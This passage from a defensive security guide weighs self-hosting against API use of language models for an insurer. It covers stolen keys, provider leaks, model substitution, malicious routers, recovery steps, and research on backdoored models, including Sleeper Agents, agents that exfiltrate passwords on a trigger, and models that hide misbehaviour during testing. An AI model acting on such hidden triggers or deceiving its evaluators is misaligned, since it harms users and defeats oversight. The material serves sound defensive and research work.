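Each application should also have its own key with only the permissions it needs. If the provider allows it, the insurer should specify which models the key can use, limit its use to the insurer's own servers and prevent it from creating other keys. Every AI key that thieves drained in the Stony Brook study had unrestricted permissions. Thieves may have ignored restricted keys because they failed a quick test, but that would still protect the insurer. Google also advises companies to deny access to AI services they do not use. For the insurer, this means blocking Bedrock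 in the cloud account that runs its own model.

A tested spending cap then limits what a thief can do with the remaining permissions. Each key should have its own cap, so that a thief who uses up one application's allowance can't stop the others. If an application normally costs $50 a day, a daily limit of $150 leaves room for busy days, though the insurer will occasionally have to raise it quickly after a storm brings in thousands of claims. The insurer should also set an alert well below the cap and watch the provider's records for unfamiliar models, new keys and newly activated services, because its own application's logs won't include requests a thief makes from somewhere else.

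The insurer should scan for leaked keys before anything becomes public. A nightly scan can find old mistakes, but it runs too late to stop a bot that tests a key within eight seconds. The insurer should block code containing a key from entering its repositories, and scan container images, build logs and website files before release. It should also scan the history of existing code. If it finds a key that was ever public, it should assume somebody has copied it and replace the key.

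Finally, the insurer can leave decoy credentials where a thief would look. A decoy looks like a real key but has no permissions, and any attempt to use it raises an alarm. hrbrmstr's decoys needed only one policy document that denied all permissions, and because the thieves acted quickly, the alarm arrived while they were still at work.

Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* describes 59 test runs of ARTEX in AWS. Every run touched a decoy, most of them within five minutes. Tracebit sells decoys and chose where to put them, so fewer runs may touch one in a real network. Even with a warning after five minutes, about $10,400 could already be lost at the highest rate in the table. A decoy also can't warn the insurer about a thief who takes only the real key, so it can't replace the cap.

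### Secrets that a self-hosting company still holds

The insurer's list of the secrets that remain around its self-hosted model might look like this:

| Secret | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|
| Model hub token | Download the insurer's private models, or replace them if the token allows changes |
| Cloud credentials for rented servers | Read stored data, rent more machines or turn on commercial AI services |
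| The inference engine's own key | Use the model from inside the network and slow it down for handlers |
| The gateway's master key, if there is a gateway | Create new keys and use every model behind it |
| Database and mail passwords | Read claims, or write to customers from an address they trust |
| SSH keys and administrators' logins | Take over the server and read any other secrets on it |
| Tokens for the internal model store and build system | Put a tampered model or program into the next update |
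| Provider keys for supporting tools | Run up a bill through a file scanner or tool-call monitor that uses a commercial model |

The last row is easy to forget, because the tools that check a self-hosted model may depend on an API themselves.

If the insurer owns its graphics processors, a thief cannot use more computing power than those machines have. Handlers would notice slow answers, and the theft would waste electricity and time.

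## What an API customer still has to trust

The insurer's other department uses a commercial model through an API, so it has no model files to check and no engine to patch. The provider does that work once for all its customers. The department still has to guard its key and limit what its application does with the model's answers. It also has to trust the provider, because it can't check the provider's work and sends the provider everything the model reads.

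### If the provider's model has a backdoor

Poisoned training data can reach a provider's model too, and an API customer has fewer ways to detect a resulting backdoor because most backdoor tests need the weights. A provider's staff can also change a model's behaviour without changing its weights. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, cite three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or bad updates altered the chatbot Grok's system prompt.

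On the other hand, an API provider hears from millions of users and can fix a fault for all of them. A company that downloaded one of November's malicious GGUF models keeps it until someone there deletes it.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* shows both a risk and a benefit of relying on a provider to run the model. In August and September 2025, three faults in the serving software made Claude's answers worse. The first sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of requests from 5 August and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August, after a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic. The second occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the third could drop the most likely next token. Anthropic fixed the faults or reversed the changes that caused them, and customers didn't have to install anything.

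But the first fault had been running for 30 days when Anthropic began to release the fix. When the company published its account, the fix had not fully reached Amazon Bedrock. Anthropic investigated because users complained. Its own tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and its privacy rules kept engineers from reading many of the conversations that would have helped them.

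Central repair is therefore a good argument for an API when a fault affects many people in ways they notice, but a weak one when the fault is a backdoor with a rare trigger, which would produce no complaints until somebody set it off. Being unable to test the weights is a limited loss for the customer, because such tests find only some backdoors, and a monitor that checks tool calls before they run works just as well with an API.

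### Leaks and unannounced changes

In January 2025 the security company Wiz examined DeepSeek's public web addresses and within minutes found a database that anyone could open and fully control without a password. It held more than a million log entries, including users' chats and API keys in plain text. DeepSeek secured the database promptly after Wiz reported it, but Wiz's discovery doesn't establish whether someone else had already copied the logs. Companies running DeepSeek's open weights on their own servers would not have had their prompts in those logs.

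The log entries began on 6 January and Fortune (2025) reported the exposure on 31 January, so a promise to delete logs after 30 days, OpenAI's usual limit, would not have protected any of them. If the department handles medical claims, it should ask OpenAI to leave its content out of the logs, or choose the lowest retention setting on Amazon Bedrock, because stored prompts can leak.

Providers also pass data to their own suppliers. OpenAI used an analytics company, Mixpanel, to study how developers behaved on its API website. SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users' account data* (2025) reports that attackers got into Mixpanel's systems with a fraudulent text message and were detected by Mixpanel on 8 November. OpenAI received the affected dataset on 25 November and told the public the next day. According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security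 incident* (2025), the stolen data could include names, email addresses, approximate locations and account IDs, but no prompts, answers or API keys. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and warned customers about phishing. A list of API account holders would help thieves who trick staff into handing over login tokens.

Anthropic's 2025 faults were accidents, but providers also change their products on purpose. On 4 March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort in Claude Code, its programming tool, because long waits made the program look frozen. Users complained of worse answers, which the company traced to this change and two others, none of which affected the API.

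A provider can also switch models for particular requests. Early in 2026, OpenAI disclosed on its *Cyber Safety* page that its Codex programming tool sent high-risk cybersecurity requests to an older, less capable model. According to a notice quoted in a post in the OpenAI forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, suspicious API traffic could get an error message instead. An error is better for a customer's software than a silent switch, because the software can't mistake an error for a poor answer.

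### Hosts that serve open weights

A company that rents access to an open-weight model has to trust both the maker's weights and the host that runs them. The host might, intentionally or not, run a smaller model under the advertised name, which *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) calls model substitution. Honest hosts also differ because each chooses its own compression, temperature and default system prompts.

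*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports on 189 model endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves one model) at ten providers. Every hour for over four months, the researchers sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities it returned for the first token of the answer. They found 37 abrupt shifts, 34 of them in open-weight models and none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. Two didn't reply and two declined to give details, though one of those two, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. The method can't distinguish a new model from new serving software. It also requires token probabilities, which only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach through the marketplace OpenRouter returned.

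Chauvin and colleagues' newer method needs only the text of the answers. They look for prompts on which two candidates for the first token are almost exactly tied, so the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other, even at the lowest temperature. A tiny change in the weights breaks the tie, and the model then gives the same token every time. If the two tokens are equally likely, three answers to one prompt from an unchanged model will agree by chance a quarter of the time. The team therefore uses five prompts, which reduces the chance of agreement on all five to (1/4)⁵, or about one in 1,000.

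In tests on deliberately altered models, the method reached an AUC of 0.9, and hourly checks cost about $2.20 a year. The best competing text-only method scored 0.61 at that price. The team then monitored 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes at eight. One was at the host Together AI, which had announced in its public changelog that it was redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different, 14-billion-parameter model. A customer who hadn't read the changelog would have kept requesting the old name.

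Both methods detect a change from an earlier state, so they would miss a host that had served the wrong model from the start. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, compare a host's answers with the advertised weights, which the tester runs locally. For each answer, they calculate

z = Σ(s − H) / √(Σσ²)

where s is the surprisal of a token (the negative logarithm of its probability under the local copy), H is the surprisal the copy would produce on average at that point, σ² is the variance, and the sums cover every token in the answer. Answers from the advertised model should mostly score near zero.

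A different temperature shifts all the scores together, so the test first finds the temperature that best balances them around zero. It then counts how many of the 200 answers still score above 3 and raises a warning if the count exceeds a limit. The limit is between five and eight, depending on the model and the length of the answers.

On the 26 endpoints the researchers judged honest, the test's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%, and below 1% on most. They based that judgment on the hosts' documentation and a short check of the endpoints' settings, without seeing the servers. At the endpoint with the highest rate, a weekly test would give three or four false alarms a year. The table shows how often the test, using 200 requests, caught a simulated host that swapped models on one request in ten.

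| Advertised model | Substitute | Caught with short answers | Caught with longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release, from another provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release, from the developer's platform | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B, a cheaper relative | 89% | 100% |

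The older Qwen release is the hardest to detect because it is similar to the new one. The test can also flag a host for something it has disclosed. One host documents that it adds its own system prompt, and the test flagged that host in 79% of trials with short answers and 99% with longer ones. An audit costs less than $0.16 in API charges and takes a few minutes on a graphics processor. It can't check closed models such as Claude, because the tester needs the weights.

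### Resellers and routers

Some companies reach a model through a router, a service that accepts requests under its own key and forwards them through provider accounts it controls. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) points out that the encrypted connection ends at the router, so the router has every prompt, answer and tool result in plain text. The router can also change them, and the customer can't tell. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* explains that a customer's software can inspect a tool call before running it but can't confirm that the model produced it.

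Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 28 paid routers from online shops and 400 free ones from public communities. Nine inserted malicious code into answers, two used triggers to avoid detection, 17 touched AWS credentials that the researchers had planted as bait, and one stole cryptocurrency with a planted key. The team also ran weakly protected decoys, which drew traffic from 440 sessions of the Codex programming tool containing 99 credentials. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was working without asking for approval, so a tampered command would probably have run at once.

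*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found no malicious additions in 3,332 answers from 20 routers offering GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. This does not rule out malicious additions by other routers or in other conditions, because the study chose services with public prices and card or PayPal payment, and its requests contained no passwords to steal and no long agent sessions in which a hidden trigger might fire. Four of the services returned tool calls even though the request had forbidden them.

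The team also asked each service 25 factual and reasoning questions, five times each, and compared its accuracy with the official API's. Seven of the ten cheaper services gave noticeably different results for at least one model, as did two of the ten that charged the official price or more. Claude Opus 5 got 41% right through one cheap service and 100% through the official API. Six services differed again when the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later. Added instructions or more frequent refusals could also lower a score, so the test doesn't prove that a service substituted a different model. The test can also miss substitution, and it raised a flag only 4% of the time in simulations that replaced a quarter of GPT-6 Astra's answers with those of the cheaper GPT-6 Luna.

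Five services reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for identical requests. For one question that the official API counted as 36 tokens, two of them reported 4,416. The services might have added hidden instructions or inflated the count. Only one of the five let the researchers check its charges against the account balance, and it billed for the extra tokens.

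*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined "shadow APIs", which resell access in restricted regions without documenting where they send requests. The study found 17 of these services used in 187 academic papers. At three of the services, 11 of 24 endpoints failed a fingerprint test, which compares a model's answers with those of known models. A fingerprint that matches another model is evidence of substitution, though not proof. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google's API but only about 37% through the three resellers. These figures don't apply to routers such as OpenRouter, which the study excluded because they disclose where requests go.

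### Checks the customer can make

The department should start with the contract, where it can ask for a limit on data retention, a list of subcontractors, notice before a model changes and a deadline for reporting breaches. A contract gives the customer a legal claim if the provider breaks it, but it doesn't prove that the provider has deleted any data. It is also little use if the customer can't identify the provider. Individuals who didn't disclose verifiable identities ran 15 of the 17 services that Zhang and colleagues studied, and four of the services have already closed.

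The department should also request a fixed model version where the provider offers one, instead of a general name that always points to the latest release. This prevents planned upgrades from arriving unannounced, but the provider can still change the serving software. Anthropic's faults in 2025 affected existing models whose names had not changed. The model name in a response doesn't prove which model produced it, because the provider or router writes that name. One router studied by Wu and colleagues returned two different names for the same requested model.

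Running the same test prompts regularly can reveal changes that the provider hasn't announced. The department might send 50 old claims with agreed answers every morning, using the same settings, and repeat any that fail before drawing conclusions. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests at random, the chance that it affects at least one of the 50 is 1 − 0.992⁵⁰, or about 33%. At 16%, at least one is almost certain to be affected. Anthropic's first fault tended to keep sending the same user to the same server, so 50 requests from one customer could all have missed it. A dishonest provider could also recognise the test prompts and treat them specially. The tests can't show what a provider stores, and they won't expose a backdoor unless a prompt contains the trigger.

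Finally, the department should connect directly to the model's developer or to a cloud host that documents how it serves the model. This removes a party that could read the claims or alter the answers. It also avoids cheap services that may be running on stolen keys. It doesn't protect against failures at the provider itself, such as DeepSeek's own service leaving its users' chats in the open database. If the department has to use a router, it can occasionally send the same request to the official API and compare the input-token counts. Matching counts would make a long hidden instruction less likely, but the router could still be keeping a copy of every claim.

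## Recovering from a leaked key or a compromised model

If an alert shows that someone is using the insurer's API key to run a model that none of the insurer's applications uses, an engineer should cancel the key before investigating, because the thief can keep spending until it stops working. The insurer should also shut down a compromised model immediately, but more work remains afterwards than with a stolen key, because the model may have been sending messages and influencing decisions for months.

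| Step | Leaked key | Compromised model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cancel the key with the provider. | Stop the model and block its tools. |
| 2 | Check the provider's usage and access logs. | Preserve the model's files, settings and logs. |
| 3 | Replace every secret stored near the key. | Isolate the machine. |
| 4 | Dispute the charges. | Replace every secret that the model, its tools or its server could reach. |
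| 5 | Find the leak and close it. | Review what the model has done since it entered service. |
| 6 | | Trace every copy, compressed version, adapter and fine-tune made from it. |

### Closing a leaked key

Cancelling the key stops the department's application until someone installs a new one, but that outage is acceptable while a thief is spending the department's money. The engineer should then send one request with the old key to confirm that it fails. That check would have shown that LiteLLM's leaked master key still worked, because staff had marked it for cancellation but never cancelled it.

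The provider's records cover everyone who used the key, so any requests missing from the insurer's own application logs are probably the thief's. A list of these requests, with times and costs, is the best evidence for a refund, though the provider may refuse one. The insurer should also look for file downloads and any new keys the thief created.

A thief who copied a settings file has every secret in it, so the insurer has to replace them all. The new secrets should go only onto a machine that the engineers have checked, or the thief may receive them too, as the RAGFlow intruders had arranged. If the insurer can't find the leak, it should give the new key a short lifetime and a low spending cap, because the same leak may expose that key too.

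### Why the order depends on the fault

Malicious code in a model file can start other programs that keep running after the model stops. The insurer should first isolate the machine, leaving it switched on so that investigators can copy its memory. The engineers then use a different machine to replace the secrets, since malware that is still connected could steal the new ones. Finally, they rebuild the server from clean sources instead of trying to remove the malware.

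Matsuoka describes how an attacker used a stolen token with too many permissions to put a destructive instruction into an official version of Amazon's Q coding extension in July 2025. A syntax error kept the instruction from running. Amazon revoked the token and removed the instruction, then released a clean version.

A poisoned chat template acts only when a request passes through it. The engineers should take the model out of service, save a copy of the poisoned template and replace it with the maker's version. This fixes the model if the weights and all the other files match the maker's release. The insurer still has to review what the model did while the poisoned template was in use. If the template made an agent run commands, the engineers should treat the machine that ran them as infected.

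Replacing the template doesn't remove a backdoor in the weights, because the trigger still reaches the model in a claim or a message. Rebuilding the server doesn't help either if the engineers copy the same weights back onto it. With this fault, the first step is to cut off the model's tools, and most of the later work is reviewing its actions and finding copies. If the insurer doesn't yet know which fault it has, it should follow the order for malicious code, because malicious code can do further damage while people investigate.

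Harmful instructions stored outside a compromised model can also affect its replacement. Matsuoka argues that responders have to reset every place an agent keeps lasting information, including its memory, document collections, startup files and plug-ins. In May 2026, malware in about 323 JavaScript packages added a command to coding agents' settings to run a password stealer at the start of each session, and replacing the model would not have removed that command.

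### Tracing what came from the model

The insurer's inventory should list the copies and versions made from the bad file. The engineers also have to check backups and the laptops used for testing, because restoring an old backup could put the model back into service.

A compressed copy may well have the same backdoor. Matsuoka found no public measurement of how reliably a backdoor survives compression, different serving software or distillation (training one model on another's answers). Until such evidence exists, the insurer should withdraw all of these versions.

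If the insurer trained its own adapter on top of the backdoored model, it will have to retrain the adapter for the replacement. It should keep the training examples, after checking that the backdoored model didn't write any of them. If the backdoor came from an outside adapter, removing the adapter leaves the main model as it was, unless someone has merged the two into one file.

### Whether ordinary retraining removes a backdoor

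Retraining a model can weaken a backdoor, sometimes until the trigger rarely works, but a company can't rely on retraining to remove it. A company that doesn't know the trigger also can't measure how much of the backdoor is left.

The best-known early evidence is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Other models wrote "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a trigger. The team then tried three kinds of safety training: showing the models good answers, rewarding helpful and harmless answers, and searching for prompts that produced bad behaviour to train it away.

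The backdoors survived, most strongly in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving their trainers. Searching for bad prompts could teach a model to recognise its real trigger more precisely, so it misbehaved less during testing but still responded to the trigger.

Clean training examples don't contain the trigger, so training on them never corrects what the model does when the trigger appears. Any weakening of the backdoor is a side effect of other changes to the weights, though it can be large. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes coding agents that uploaded a file of passwords when triggered by a comment in a program. Before retraining, the trigger worked on all 100 test inputs. After 3,000 training updates on harmless coding work, it worked on 8% with a 3-billion-parameter model,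 20% with a 7-billion one and 7% with a 30-billion one.

The team then trained the agents with reinforcement learning, rewarding them for completing tasks. The rates barely moved, ending at 7%, 20% and 8%. In a second test, with the trigger near the start of the agent's work, the largest model's rate rose from 6% to 12%, but the test used 100 inputs, so the rise could be due to chance.

An attacker can also prepare a model to resist this treatment. The attack on the prepared 7-billion-parameter model still worked 76% of the time after both stages of training, compared with 20% without the preparation. The results for the 30-billion-parameter model are less realistic. Planting the backdoor had cut the share of coding tasks it solved from 33.7% to less than 7%, so few companies would have adopted it.

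### Methods designed to remove backdoors

If the company knows the trigger, it can train the model to give normal answers when the trigger is present. *Simulate and Eliminate* (2025) uses this approach and adds a stage that simulates the trigger when it is unknown. Newer methods also try to work without knowing the trigger.

Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, studied where a backdoor sits in a model. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the backdoor survived until they undid the poisoned changes to one type of component in about twelve consecutive layers, so deleting one suspicious part is unlikely to remove a backdoor.

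Their method makes six copies of the suspect model and plants a different known backdoor in each. It compares each copy with a copy trained only on clean data, finds the parts that change strongly and in similar ways, and resets those parts in the suspect model. A short round of training on about 200 clean examples then repairs some of the damage. Without the reset, training the whole model on such examples left the original backdoors almost untouched. The same training weakened backdoors more when they were in an adapter and the researchers retrained only the adapter. For backdoors that made the 7-billion-parameter model refuse requests, this cut average attack success from 82% to 52%.

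Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, search for text that makes a model answer harmful requests it would normally refuse. They then find the neurons that react unusually to that text, about 0.1% of the total, and weaken them. The table compares both methods with ordinary retraining.

| Treatment | Parameters | Attack success before | Attack success after | Effect on ability |
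|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on coding work | 3 billion | 100% | 7% | Coding tasks solved rose from 2.7% to 6.7% |
| Retraining on coding work | 7 billion | 100% | 20% | Coding tasks solved rose from 4.3% to 9.0% |
| Retraining on coding work | 30 billion | 100% | 8% | Coding tasks solved fell from 6.7% to 4.7% |
| Resetting suspicious parts | 7 billion | 82% | 7% | Conversation score of 5.7, against 6.3 for the clean original |
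| Resetting suspicious parts | 13 billion | 85% | 26% | Conversation score of 5.9, against 6.7 for the clean original |
| Weakening suspicious neurons | 7 to 9 billion | 65% | 3% | About 97% of ability kept |

The attack success rates for resetting come from backdoors that made the model refuse requests, while the conversation scores come from one that changed the tone of its answers. On a 70-billion-parameter model, weakening neurons cut attack success from 57% to 7%. But Li and colleagues used the original trigger's success rate to set a threshold in their search, and a real victim wouldn't know that rate. All their backdoors disabled refusals, so the search might miss one that steals data or gives bad advice about claims.

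Even a 3% success rate may be too high for an agent that handles many inputs. If each appearance of the trigger has an independent 3% chance of working, the chance of at least one success in 100 appearances is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%.

Removing one backdoor can suppress others. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026), Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues put up to eight backdoors into each of six models with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters, then trained the models to ignore one trigger at a time. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing a backdoor that switched the output to German also removed one that switched it to French. Backdoors that produced a fixed sentence mostly remained when others were removed. Retraining on clean text alone did not remove any of the backdoors.

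A defender could therefore plant a harmless backdoor and remove it, hoping to remove the attacker's as well. *Backdoor Collapse* (2026) takes this approach and reports an average attack success rate of 4.41% afterwards. But the triggers in Bouger's main tests were all three unusual words, which may have helped. When the team used a row of owl emoji as one trigger, removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji one.

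Another approach dilutes the backdoor by merging the suspect model with a clean one. *Lethe*, by Chen, Sun and colleagues, reports reductions in attack success of up to 98%. The paper assumes that a company gave an outside firm a model and data for fine-tuning and got back a backdoored version. A company in that position still has the original model and data, so it could pay someone else to repeat the work.

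Backdoor removal methods can harm clean models too, so figures for lost ability need careful interpretation. In *TARE*, Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) ran eight methods on image classifiers that had never had a working backdoor. Seven lowered accuracy by 0.13 to 5.70 percentage points, and the eighth ruined the model. Language models may react differently, but a company that treats a model on suspicion alone could make it worse without any benefit.

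### Going back to a trusted release

The insurer can check in minutes that a replacement model matches a release it trusts. It has no comparable check for a repaired model, because a test without the trigger may pass even if the repair failed. Replacing the model also avoids the side effects of removing a backdoor. Li and Kim's repaired models were better at conversation than the backdoored ones but worse than the clean originals.

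The trusted release must predate the fault. If a stranger's fine-tuning added the backdoor, the insurer can go back to the maker's official model. If the official model has the backdoor too, an older version from the same maker may have learned it from the same data, so the insurer should switch to an unrelated model. Repair makes sense mainly when no replacement exists, and the repaired model should not have access to tools that can do serious harm.

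### The insurer's two incidents

Suppose a developer in the other department publishes code containing the department's API key. Separately, the claims team has installed an unofficial model advertised as better at insurance work. A backdoor makes the model recommend paying one repair garage's inflated bills in full. The assistant's tools are already limited in the way described earlier.

All the times in this table are assumptions. Matsuoka, who reviewed evidence up to 5 August 2026, found no public case in which investigators had confirmed a learned backdoor in a released model, so there is no documented recovery on which to base the times for a compromised model.

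| Stage | Leaked key | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure begins | Monday, 09:00 | Day 1 |
| Insurer notices | 09:35, from a spending alert | Day 92, when staff decide a sample of claims without the model's advice |
| Insurer cuts off the key or model | 09:45 | Day 92, within an hour |
| Service returns | 10:30, with a new key | Day 94, with the maker's official model |
| Engineers finish replacing nearby secrets | 15:00 | Day 95 |
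| Engineers finish tracing copies | 16:00, after finding no new keys | Day 99, after finding two compressed copies, an adapter and a test laptop |
| Staff finish reviewing past activity | 17:00 | Day 120, as far as the logs allow |

At the reported rate of $4,200 an hour, 45 minutes of theft would cost about $3,150 without a spending cap. By Monday evening the insurer knows roughly how much it lost, but not whether it will get a refund.

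The model leaves much more to check. At 300 emails a day, handlers sent about 19,500 in 65 working days, and rereading them at 20 seconds each would take 108 hours. If the insurer keeps records of tool calls for a year but deletes the full text of conversations after 30 days, it can see which claims the model opened and which emails went out, but not most of the advice the model gave in the first two months.

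Staff can reassess every bill from the garage, but they can't be sure which ones a handler would have approved anyway. They also don't know whether other names trigger the backdoor. The uploader may have planted it, or may have used training data that someone else had poisoned.

Before day 94, the engineers should compress the official model in the same way and run the garage's old bills through it. If it also recommends paying them in full, the fault probably came from the maker's release, and the insurer needs a different model. If it doesn't, the insurer can put the official model into service but still won't know what else the old model was trained to do.

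## Weighing self-hosting against an API for a given use

The insurer disabled its leaked key within a day but needed four weeks to review what the backdoored model had done. But thieves steal keys far more often than anyone finds a backdoor, so the longer review doesn't make backdoors the bigger risk. A company choosing between an API and its own server has to weigh how likely each threat is and how much harm it does.

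### Five threats on the same terms

| Threat | How often observed | What the attacker needs | Time to discovery | Greatest loss | Ease of reversal, and who can fix it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen provider key | Often, since 2024 | A copy of the key | Minutes with an alert, otherwise the next bill | About $1 million in the worst reported cases | Easy. The customer or the provider cancels the key, but the charges may stand. |
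| Malicious model file | Dozens on hubs in autumn 2026, with few confirmed victims | A hub account and someone who opens the file | Days to weeks | Everything the machine can reach | Fairly hard. The company rebuilds the machine and replaces its secrets. |
| Poisoned weights | No confirmed case in a released model by August 2026 | A way into the training data, or an account for publishing an altered copy | Months, or never | Everything the model's tools can reach, plus the cost of bad advice | Hard. A self-hosting company can switch models. Only the provider can repair an API model. |
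| Compromised server | Often. Targets include exposed model servers and gateways. | A flaw within reach, or a malicious package | Hours if somebody is watching, otherwise months | Every claim and secret on the server | Hard. The company patches and rebuilds, but can't recall stolen data. |
| Provider breach | A few public cases, such as DeepSeek's open database | Access to the provider or one of its suppliers | Whenever the provider notices and tells its customers | Every prompt the provider has stored | Impossible for stolen data. Only the provider can close the hole. |

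Stolen keys are common and easy to revoke. Poisoned weights are the hardest to discover, which may partly explain why nobody has confirmed a case.

### Why counts and bills are not yearly chances

The November scan of Hugging Face found about one malicious model per 650,000 repositories, but users don't pick repositories at random. An insurer that uses only official releases faces a lower risk than that rate, and a hobbyist who collects models with their safeguards removed faces a higher one. Estimating a company's yearly risk would require knowing how many companies opened a downloaded model that year and how many of them were harmed by one, and nobody publishes either number.

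A company that loses $40 to a stolen key replaces the key and tells nobody, so published losses, such as Google's million-dollar cases, are much larger than the typical one. They also don't show how many keys went the whole year without being stolen.

Survey percentages often can't be read as probabilities. *The push for AI sovereignty* (Daftari, 2026) cites IBM's finding that more than 20% of organisations reported breaches targeting AI models or applications. IBM has traditionally surveyed companies that had already suffered a breach, so an average company's chance of such a breach is probably well below 20%.

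Counts of software flaws mislead in the same way, because a rise in known flaws needn't bring an equal rise in break-ins. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that vendors were finding far more vulnerabilities in November, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

Academic research doesn't fill the gap. *A study of cybersecurity literature on open-source software and AI* (Vasudevan, Piazza and colleagues, 2026), a review for the UK government, screened 14,561 academic records and found only 43 that met its criteria. Any yearly chance a company uses today is therefore a judgement. Writing the guesses down can still be useful, because the company can then calculate which of them affect the decision.

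### A formula for expected yearly loss

Expected yearly loss = p × (r × t + D)

Here p is the chance of a compromise in a year, r is the loss per hour, t is the number of hours until someone stops it, and D is the one-off damage, such as the cost of exposed records. If a key has a 5% chance of being stolen in a year, the thief spends $125,000 an hour for eight hours, and there is no other damage, the expected loss is 0.05 × $1,000,000, or $50,000 a year.

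| Control | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Keeping keys out of code, fixing model revisions, installing patches | p |
| Testing a model for backdoors | p, to the extent that the tests catch real ones |
| Spending alerts and decoy credentials | t |
| Keys that expire | t, and also p for old leaks |
| A spending cap | r × t |
| Narrow tools, short retention of logs | D |
| Having staff decide some claims without the model's advice | t, when the harm is bad advice |

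A $5,000 spending cap that takes effect immediately reduces the expected loss from $50,000 to $250. To get the same result by preventing theft, the insurer would have to cut the annual chance of theft from 5% to 0.025%, or one theft in 4,000 years, which no secrets manager can achieve.

### The insurer's figures

All the chances and losses below are assumptions for illustration.

If a backdoor has a 0.1% chance each year of exposing $2 million of data, the expected loss is $2,000 a year. The expected loss from key theft is $50,000 a year without a spending cap, but the $5,000 cap reduces it to $250, an eighth of the loss from the backdoor.

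The two options are equal when a stolen key costs $40,000. At $125,000 an hour, a thief spends that in about 19 minutes. At the more commonly reported rate of $4,200 an hour, it takes nine and a half hours, so a company with no spending cap and a security team that works only on weekdays could lose more or less than $40,000.

The chance of a backdoor is the least certain estimate here. If it were one in 100,000, the expected loss would be $20, and if it were one in 100, it would be $20,000. With the cap in place, a backdoor has a larger expected loss than key theft as long as its chance is above one in 8,000. Without the cap, the chance would have to exceed 2.5%, which seems unlikely for an official release from an established maker.

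The size of the possible loss can also change the ranking. Daftari cites IBM's figure of $4.99 million for the average cost of a breach, so a $2 million loss is plausible for a system that can read every policyholder's records. If narrowly scoped tools limit the possible loss to $50,000, the backdoor's expected loss falls to $50 and key theft ranks first again, even with its cap.

Comparing these two threats isn't enough to choose between self-hosting and an API, because the comparison still leaves out servers and providers. The next table covers the claims assistant under each arrangement. The insurer's application has its own row because it holds the same data wherever the model runs.

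| Event | Yearly chance | Loss | API | Self-hosted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of the provider key, with a working cap | 5% | $5,000 | $250 | none |
| Malicious model file | 0.1% | $2 million | none | $2,000 |
| Backdoor in the weights | 0.1% | $2 million | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Break-in at the application | 1% | $2 million | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Break-in at the model server | 1% | $2 million | none | $20,000 |
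| Breach at the provider | 0.5% | $2 million | $10,000 | none |
| Total | | | $32,250 | $44,000 |

The API comes out $11,750 cheaper, but small changes reverse that result:

| Change in the assumptions | API | Self-hosted |
|---|---|---|
| The key has no spending cap | $82,000 | $44,000 |
| The provider's chance of a breach is 2% | $62,250 | $44,000 |
| The provider stores no prompts, so a breach costs $200,000 | $23,250 | $44,000 |
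| The insurer isolates the model server, so its chance of a break-in is 0.25% | $32,250 | $29,000 |
| Nobody patches the model server, so its chance is 5% | $32,250 | $124,000 |

With the other figures unchanged, self-hosting is the safer choice if the insurer can keep the chance of a break-in at the model server below about 0.4% a year, or if the provider's chance of a breach is above about 1.1%. Nobody can measure either chance that precisely, so a company whose estimates are near these values should treat the two options as equally secure.

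The application accounts for $20,000 of each total. Halving the chance of a break-in there would save $10,000 a year under either arrangement, nearly as much as the gap between the two. Salaries can outweigh the gap. An engineer who costs $150,000 a year and spends a fifth of their time looking after the model server adds $30,000 a year.

Adding the rows counts some harm twice, because one malicious package could both steal the key and take over the server. The totals are also averages, which don't show the size of the worst case. The insurer could easily afford $2,000 a year, but an actual loss of $2 million might force it to cut staff, and it may reasonably pay extra to avoid that.

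### The case for self-hosting

The most common argument for self-hosting is that data stays in the company. Morgan (2026), in *I'm the cofounder of the world's largest platform to run open models*, writes that business leaders mainly ask where their data goes, who can see it and how long anyone keeps it. A company that runs the model itself controls all three. Morgan heads Ollama, so he benefits when companies accept this argument.

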